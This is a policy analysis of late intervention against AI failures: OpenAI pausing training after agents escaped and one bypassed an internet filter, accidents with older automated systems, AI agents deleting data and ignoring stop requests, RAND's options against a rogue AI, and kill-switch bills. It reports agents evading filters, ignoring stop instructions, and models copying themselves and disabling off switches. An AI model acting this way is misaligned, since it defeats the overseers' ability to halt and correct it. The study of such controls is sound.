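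The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that one new monitor, now mandatory for OpenAI's most capable training runs, adds about 20% to the computing those runs need. The pause rule will also cause some false stops.

### The incident of 20 September

After the stop, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It used the time to strengthen its research systems. A second incident still followed on 20 September, two months after the stop. An agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

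OpenAI stopped the affected run. By 25 September it had also announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India presented the chatbot query as the trigger, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

Without the times of the query, the alert and the stop, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the company met its 30-minute targets. A single query takes seconds, so meeting the targets could not have prevented it, though a quick stop could have limited what the agent did next.

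The wider pause took no more than five days, compared with six days from the 19 July alert to the end of all training and use of the research model. It also covered models that had done nothing wrong in this incident. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. In July, OpenAI had restarted its cyber tests within two days, after repairing the one route it knew about.

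## Other accidents and what late action changed

OpenAI's staff had days to stop their agents. Three well-documented accidents with older automated systems left far less time, from an hour and a half down to a twentieth of a second. Accident investigations, like the incident database, start from failures, so they show in detail how late action goes wrong but not how often.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

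On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

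The car was travelling at 44 mph when it first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its classification of her switched between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and it discarded her earlier positions at each change, so it did not detect that she was walking across the road. It did not calculate that a collision was coming until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

By then, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to apply. The limits were 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for how quickly it could increase. When avoiding a hazard required more than that, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber intended the delay to give the software time to check that the hazard was real, or the human operator time to take over. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car would brake. Otherwise it would sound an alarm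 and slow down gently, without braking hard to make the collision less severe.

Uber used the delay because false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave her no signal when the delay began. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to respond. The operator had a television show streaming on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

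The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what harder braking could have changed. Based on those speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when it detected the coming collision. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², on that road. Only the first row of the table is measured. The other rows are estimates from the braking formula, not NTSB findings, and they assume that the woman would still have been in the car's path.

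| Braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 mph |
| Full braking, after the one-second delay | about 36 mph |
| Uber's limits, no delay | 31–35 mph |
| Same maximum, but building up four times as fast, no delay | about 23 mph |
| Full braking, taking 0.3 seconds to start, no delay | about 19 mph |
| Full braking, starting instantly, no delay | stops just short |

The rule against braking to soften a crash did little harm by itself, because the delay had already used up most of the time available to brake. If Uber had dropped only that rule, the car would have hit the woman at 36 mph at best. Dropping the delay as well would have achieved little, because the limit on how quickly braking could build up meant that it needed 1.4 seconds to reach its permitted maximum. If Uber had dropped all three restrictions, the car might have hit her at 19 mph, with a quarter of the energy.

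These estimates are more optimistic than the NTSB's calculation that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before the impact. The NTSB allowed for the 2.1 seconds the car needs to stop, but a braking car also takes longer to reach the point of impact, which leaves a little more time.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber switched this off during self-driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before the impact. In 17 versions, the car would have missed her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit her at under 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but in a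 track test by the British firm Thatcham Research, the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay, allowed braking to soften a collision, let braking build up four times as fast, and kept Volvo's system on. It reported no increase in false alarms, which is encouraging but limited evidence because Uber was by then testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45.

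### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then drove on with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the timeline from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. However, the timings come from the taxi's own records and are unflattering to the company.

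The taxi could have avoided hitting the woman by braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. It sent the command to brake about half a second later and had slowed by only 0.5 mph when it hit her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began to move again at 1.83 seconds.

Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions, to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". The term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that led the taxi to drive on when it should have made an emergency stop. The taxi failed to detect where the woman was, and it misidentified both the part of the car that had hit her and its own location.

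Pulling over is a sensible default after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise's cars had drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the design. But pulling over was the wrong response with a person under the car. The safe default therefore depends on the information the system has. If a car has hit something and its sensors can't locate everyone nearby, staying still is the better default, even if it holds up traffic.

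Standing still would also have given people time to help. Remote staff connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already dragging the woman. One of them recalled seeing her thrown onto the hood, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Even so, they might not have made the right decision. Cruise first classed the accident as minor because its remote staff had described it that way. If the taxi had paused briefly and then restarted automatically, the accident might therefore have ended just as badly. The taxi needed to stay still until somebody had checked under it and given it permission to move.

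A later stop did reduce the harm. The woman's body resisted the movement of the car, and one of its front wheels began to spin. The software still hadn't recognised that there was a person under the car, but its general check for abnormal movement treated the spinning wheel as a fault. It began to stop the taxi 5.8 seconds after the first impact, and the taxi came to a halt three seconds later. Without this stop, the taxi might have dragged her up to 30 metres, so stopping may have prevented as much as four-fifths of the dragging.

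Stopping one taxi did not reduce the risk from the rest of the fleet. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, but the company kept its other driverless cars on the road. Its chief executive described the accident as an extremely rare event. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, on 24 October. In the meantime, Cruise could have reduced the risk without taking the fleet off the road, for instance by making every car stay stopped after a collision until a person released it.

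### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings, and paid $12 million. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets.

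The fault began when a Knight technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent out the firm's orders, and nobody noticed. The eighth server still held an old trading program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched the old program on, so orders meant for the new code started the old program on the eighth server. The old program should have stopped once it had filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that made it stop.

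The first signs came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the old program by name. It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. If somebody had understood them, Knight would have had 89 minutes to repair the server or keep it from trading.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. Senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold another $3.15 billion that it would have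 to buy back.

While the orders were still going out, the technology team tried to repair the system. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. But those servers also still had the old program, and incoming orders now started it there. If orders were spread evenly across the servers, up to eight times as many new orders would have triggered the fault.

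Rolling back one part of a system is normally cautious, because the previous version is known to work, but it is safe only if that version can handle what the rest of the system now sends it. Here the previous version had worked only while no order carried the setting that started the old program, and customers' orders now carried it. The team had no time to check for such a conflict while the system was trading.

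The loss averages about $10 million a minute, so disconnecting the system after 15 minutes would have saved about $300 million if the loss had built up evenly. It probably didn't, because the faulty repair increased the number of bad orders and Knight still had to get rid of the unwanted positions after the orders stopped. The SEC's order does not say when the repair took place, so nobody can work out from it how much the repair added to the loss.

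Disconnecting the system, which carried about 1% of trading in US-listed shares, would have delayed customers' orders or sent them elsewhere. But this would probably have cost far less than $10 million a minute, so by the action threshold, staff had good reason to disconnect it before they knew the cause. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate procedures for such an incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

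An automatic limit could have acted much sooner. The account where the shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. At the morning's average pace, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Knight also had a warning the previous October, when a desk mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

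### AI agents that deleted data in 2026

Two cases from 2026 involve AI agents, but they rest on the accounts of those affected, not an official investigation. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, described an agent that kept deleting her email while she told it to stop. At PocketOS, a software company, an agent reportedly deleted a database within seconds.

Yue noticed the deletions in time to object, so speed alone doesn't explain what happened. Her instruction to stop was only a message, which the agent either disregarded or had not yet processed. Ending the program or cancelling its access to the mailbox would have worked in either case, if she could reach those controls quickly.

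At PocketOS, by contrast, the deletion happened too fast for a person to respond. Only measures already in place, such as a queue for deletions, could have prevented the loss.

Deleted email is also often easier to recover than a deleted database. Many mail services keep deleted messages for a while, whereas the owner of a deleted database usually depends on a backup that the agent could not reach.

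### How the cases compare

In the table, the time available starts at the first sign of trouble where the records allow it. For Cruise, it is the time between the taxi's first stop and the start of the dragging.

| Case | Time available | Time needed | Action taken | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 5.6 seconds from first detection, 1.2 from recognising the collision | One-second delay, then 2.1 seconds to brake to rest | Alarm and gentle slowing at 0.2 seconds | Little or none |
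| Cruise | 0.05 seconds | Up to 5 seconds for staff to connect, plus time to decide | Automatic pull-over, then a stop after the wheel spun | Pull-over dragged the woman 6 metres; the stop may have prevented another 24 |
| Knight Capital | 89 minutes | About 134 minutes until the orders stopped | Removed the new code, later stopped the orders | Removal made the losses worse; the stop ended the bad orders |
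| Yue's email | Enough to send messages | Not established | Told the agent to stop | It kept deleting |
| PocketOS | Seconds | Longer than a person had | None in time | Database deleted |

The amount of time available does not reliably predict the outcome. Knight had by far the longest warning and still failed to stop its system before trading began, while Volvo's braking system might have saved the woman in Tempe with 1.4 seconds' notice. The difference was that Volvo had connected its sensors directly to the brakes, whereas Knight's emails and account limit depended on someone noticing them.

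Cruise could also have kept its taxi stopped, and Knight could have disconnected its router, while people found out what was wrong. Instead, the next action in each case relied on a mistaken diagnosis. The taxi's software registered a side impact, and Knight's engineers blamed the new code. Uber's car did not have this option at 43 mph, because doing nothing meant driving on towards the woman.

Hindsight makes some of these warnings look clearer than they were. Whether Knight's staff could reasonably have acted on the 97 emails depends on how many similar messages they received on ordinary mornings. The $2 million limit is a better example of a missed opportunity, because Knight had already decided how large a position the account should hold and only had to make the software enforce it.

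## Studies and proposed laws on catastrophic loss of control

No AI system has yet spread beyond anyone's ability to stop it and caused a catastrophe, so there is no direct evidence of how well late intervention would work. Researchers have had to reason from hypothetical cases, and lawmakers have had to rely on smaller incidents that people managed to stop.

### Global measures against a rogue AI

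*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers an AI that acts outside human control and has copied itself around the world, or is about to. It assumes the authorities have already established that the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat. It examines three measures with global reach that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

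The most destructive option is to set off nuclear weapons in space, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. A strong pulse covers a fairly small area, and Vermeer estimates that reaching a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 detonations. Ordinary buildings weaken the pulse, and large data centres may weaken it more than most. Power grids are more vulnerable, but people also depend on them. Other nuclear states might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate.

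The purpose of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. But the internet has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks connect, over 600 undersea cables in use or planned, and many private and satellite links, with no central switch to turn them all off. Interfering with the systems that direct internet traffic or look up addresses might be quicker, but a capable AI could find other routes, and stored address records would keep most lookups working for about a day. Meanwhile, payments, traffic control and emergency services could fail. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove its copies without the internet to coordinate the work.

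Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. One kind would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. This second kind could draw on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computing power it could find. But the tool might need as much independence as the rogue AI to keep up with it, and people could then lose control of the tool as well.

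He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective, that prevention therefore matters most, and that governments should plan joint responses before a crisis.

A small change to the action threshold shows how much reliability matters. If q is the chance that a measure works, taking it is worthwhile on average only if

p × q × B > C.

Suppose a global shutdown would do a quarter as much harm as the catastrophe it might avert. If it has an even chance of working, the authorities should use it only if they are more than 50% sure of the threat. If its chance of working is below 25%, they should not use it even if they are certain of the threat. When the threat is human extinction, the harm averted may be so great that an unreliable measure is still worth trying, provided it doesn't do more damage to people's ability to fight back than to the AI. Vermeer sets this last condition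 for using the nuclear option.

His study leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. If the authorities can identify specific targets, he expects these to be better than an electromagnetic pulse, so his pessimism about global measures is not a reason to avoid local ones.

### Degrees of loss of control

Whether late action can help depends partly on what "loss of control" means. In a playbook for policymakers published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition. Several definitions cover only cases with no clear path to regaining control, so under them late action is almost useless. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't require the loss to be irreversible.

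Stix and colleagues instead sort events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" does some harm but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a deviation, because the company contained it within days.

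Late action is most useful against bounded loss of control, where much of the harm may still lie ahead and a costly stop can end it. The boundaries are rough, though. They are based partly on 12 scenarios in the literature and use economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence.

They advise organisations to restrict a system before anything goes wrong. An organisation should decide whether a use is high-stakes, as in the military or critical infrastructure, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. It should then remove any tools the task doesn't require and limit the permissions for the rest. An agent that schedules maintenance at a power station, for example, may need to read sensor data but not to operate the circuit breakers. The researchers also warn that a future system might persuade its users to give it more access.

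The playbook predicts that economic and strategic pressure will lead society into a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control. Misalignment, where a system's goals differ from those its developers intended, could then trigger that loss. An ordinary malfunction could too, so solving alignment would not remove the danger, and society would have to keep up its testing, monitoring and emergency plans indefinitely. The argument is theoretical, and the playbook doesn't estimate how likely any scenario is.

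### What scenarios can establish

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, the organisers told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading worldwide. A key need was to establish who was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it.

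The week's delay was scripted, so it doesn't measure how long attribution takes, but a delay of days is realistic. Hugging Face stopped the attack of July 2026 without knowing its source, and OpenAI took several more days to trace it to its own agents. Vermeer's scenario begins once the authorities know what they are facing, so it omits this stage, which may be the longest part of the stopping time.

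Scenarios help identify the assumptions behind a plan, and one doubtful assumption is enough to make a plan unreliable. For example, if an internet shutdown works only when the AI can't find another route, and nobody can rule out another route, a government shouldn't rely on a shutdown. Showing that a plan would work is much harder than showing that it's unreliable, because something nobody thought of may go wrong.

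The results also depend on the abilities that the writer gives the AI. Several of Vermeer's objections are that a sufficiently clever AI could get around the measure. That is true of almost any measure, but a less capable AI might fail to do so. A scenario cannot establish how likely a catastrophe is or how quickly the harm would grow. A partial shutdown might save many lives if the harm accumulates steadily, but none if it is all-or-nothing and has already happened.

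### The AI Kill Switch Act

A government can enforce a stop only if someone is able to carry it out. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, end all access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

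The Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage, interference with a lawful shutdown, and a system hiding its actions from a monitor. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, and an appeal would not suspend the order. A company that defied the order could be fined $20 million a day. A company at the revenue minimum earns about $1.4 million a day from the technology, so it could not afford to keep paying the fine instead of complying.

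Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who introduced the bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, argues in his office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, yet developers are not required to keep a working way to intervene. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast, and expects companies with good controls to win more customers. But if customers rewarded good controls that reliably, companies would hardly need a law. The better argument for the bill is that much of the harm from a rogue system would fall on people who never chose to use it, so companies have too little reason to pay for protection.

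The bill only directs the Secretary to consider requiring that developers be able to throttle their systems, although its sponsors describe this as a requirement. It also sets no maximum time for a stop, so a company whose shutdown procedure takes two days might comply. The Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred, which will often be too late to prevent the harm, though concealment or resistance could justify an order before anyone is hurt.

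Lieu and Moran cite the Hugging Face attack, but the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) discusses whether the bill would cover an attack that began in a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exclusion may not apply once a company's agents have escaped. But the bill covers only companies that offer the technology to others, and the model responsible for most of the attack was unreleased. It is also unclear whether the revenue test applies to each model separately. If it does, a new model would have no revenue from the previous year and would be exempt when people know least about it. The Secretary could correct this by updating the definitions.

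Semafor raises the objection that clever models may resist being switched off, and says that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable their off switch. This is another reason to keep the controls outside the model, but the controls are still useful, since most harmful systems on record did nothing to resist a stop.

As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, it will have to wait for the next Congress, in which Lieu will be part of the Democratic majority's leadership.

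The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would allow intervention earlier. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An earlier order could prevent more harm, but it would usually rest on weaker evidence and be more likely to stop development unnecessarily. The bill would also require incident reports and outside reviews. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was with the Energy and Commerce Committee and might get a hearing in November. By 1 December, its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,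 Frame and colleagues, 2026). The two disagree partly over how far the bill should override state laws.

In September, other members of Congress announced two bills but had not introduced them by the middle of the month. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards agency develop ways to find, track and control AI agents, which could help operators who don't have a complete list of their agents. The other bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI, which would remove the need to stop such a system if every country enforced the same ban.

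### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government has already stopped two advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without any such law. The Commerce Department issued its order on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's public release. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the model down. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a classifier to block the demonstrated method of bypassing its safeguards.

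Anthropic acted quickly because it controlled access to the models and chose to comply. The case is therefore good evidence about ending a public service, but not about recovering an escaped system. At OpenAI in July, finding the last running copy of a model inside the company took almost ten days.

Restarting took 19 days. The wait was useful to the extent that Anthropic spent it repairing the weakness that had led to the order. In Perez's view, current stopping laws almost entirely lack this kind of staged return, with conditions that depend on evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act also doesn't specify what a company must show before it can restart.

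An order aimed only at foreign nationals cut off every user because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign nationals. The bill would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, but that helps only if they know which accounts an order covers. To avoid another complete withdrawal, a company would also need better information about its users.

It is unclear whether the withdrawal prevented any harm. The government disclosed no specific security finding, and Anthropic said that other public models had comparable abilities. If so, people who wanted to misuse Fable 5 could have used another model. Lieu and Moran cite the episode in support of their bill, but a known way around a model's safeguards that caused no harm might not count as a covered incident. The FRONTIER Act's test of imminent risk would fit the case better, if the government could show that the risk was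 catastrophic.

### The UK government's objection

Some British parliamentarians have tried to add a kill switch to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed emergency powers to shut down data centres or AI systems that pose a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, hold regular exercises and take corrective measures before restarting. The exercises would show how long a shutdown takes, which the American bill would leave unknown. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords as a "vital safety net".

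The UK government rejected the call for a "kill switch" on 11 September. Its spokesperson said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not prevent their development or misuse elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, also thinks one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and control of the whole infrastructure, the Slovenian magazine Monitor reports in *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

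The objection is sound for a model that runs abroad. Ministers could block access to it from Britain, but copies elsewhere would keep running. But the amendments also covered data centres in Britain. If an agent in one of them were attacking hospitals, shutting down the data centre would end that agent's part in the attack, even if the same model remained available in other countries. The government's argument therefore shows that a national switch would be incomplete, but not that it would be useless.

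Harm to people who depend on the service is a better reason for caution. A data centre that hosts a dangerous agent may also host hospital records or a company's payroll. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses that rely on a model covered by the American bill. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, supported the proposed British powers but warned that reliance on foreign providers already gives other countries a kill switch over British services. His company would benefit from a move to domestic providers, but the Fable 5 order supports his point, because a decision in Washington cut off users everywhere.

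Parliament had not voted on the Lords proposal by 14 September. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents occur and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The details will come in later regulations, after consultation with industry.

### Existing rules on stopping

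Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state requirement improves on a bare kill switch because it rules out a halt that leaves the system dangerous. But Perez objects that provisions like this rarely specify who may stop a system, when, what counts as a safe state, or who is responsible if nobody acts in time. A company could therefore install a working button and still have nobody with the authority to press it at night.

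Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements for stopping AI systems. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. The count only roughly measures protection, since one binding law can affect more systems than many voluntary frameworks. The lack of complete rules on coordination is arguably a bigger problem for AI agents, because several companies share control of them.

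As a remedy, he proposes a duty to maintain a stop at every point where someone can halt an agent, along with emergency powers over the infrastructure. Regulators and independent evaluators would also get access to the evidence they need to justify a stop. Without that access, a regulator would have to ask the company whether its system is dangerous, and the answer may come too late for a stop to help.

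### Slowing development

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to develop new capabilities more slowly. He proposed placing evaluators inside the companies and coordinating checkpoints as capabilities increase. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had called for an international capacity to control the pace of AI development.

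Vermeer's findings make a strong case for acting early, since governments may have no reliable way to counter a dangerous system once it has spread. Slower development would also give developers more time to build safety controls before the next models arrive. If a shutdown system for each new generation of models takes a year to build and test, and a generation arrives every six months, the controls are always two generations behind. With eighteen months between generations, they would be ready six months before the next one.

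According to WLRN, President Trump dismissed the calls, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Slowing down delays useful systems as well as dangerous ones. A company that slows down alone may also lose ground to competitors that don't, so the proposal depends on coordination.

Perez objects that slowing development doesn't address how to stop the systems already in use. Today's agents can already delete a database or attack another company. Slower development also helps only if people use the time to improve their controls.

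### Preparing for stops that fail

Perez therefore wants safeguards for when a stop fails, including backups that don't depend on AI. He argues that failure in complex and tightly connected systems is normal and that society should plan for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, argues more broadly that society should prepare to reduce the harm from AI capabilities it can't keep from spreading.

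Backups also make it easier to decide to halt a model. Suppose halting a widely used model would avert $10 billion of damage if the model is dangerous, but would cost its users $2 billion. The halt is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 20%. If the users could switch to backup systems and lose only $500 million, the threshold would fall to 5%, and the authorities could act on much weaker evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act partly reflects this, because the Secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model, though an earlier version is a poor backup if it has the same fault.

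Other preparations could stop a failure from spreading. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Without the weights, it would be much harder for a rogue system to set up copies that its developer can't switch off. Stix and colleagues want emergency plans that are easy to put into effect, and Vermeer wants countries to agree on a joint response before a crisis.

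All of this takes money and practice, and nobody sees the benefit unless something goes wrong. A water company that can run its pumps by hand today may lose that ability when its experienced staff retire. Preparation also helps most when the failure is limited. People can use manual pumps while someone repairs the system, but no backup would help after a permanent loss of control that left nobody to use it.
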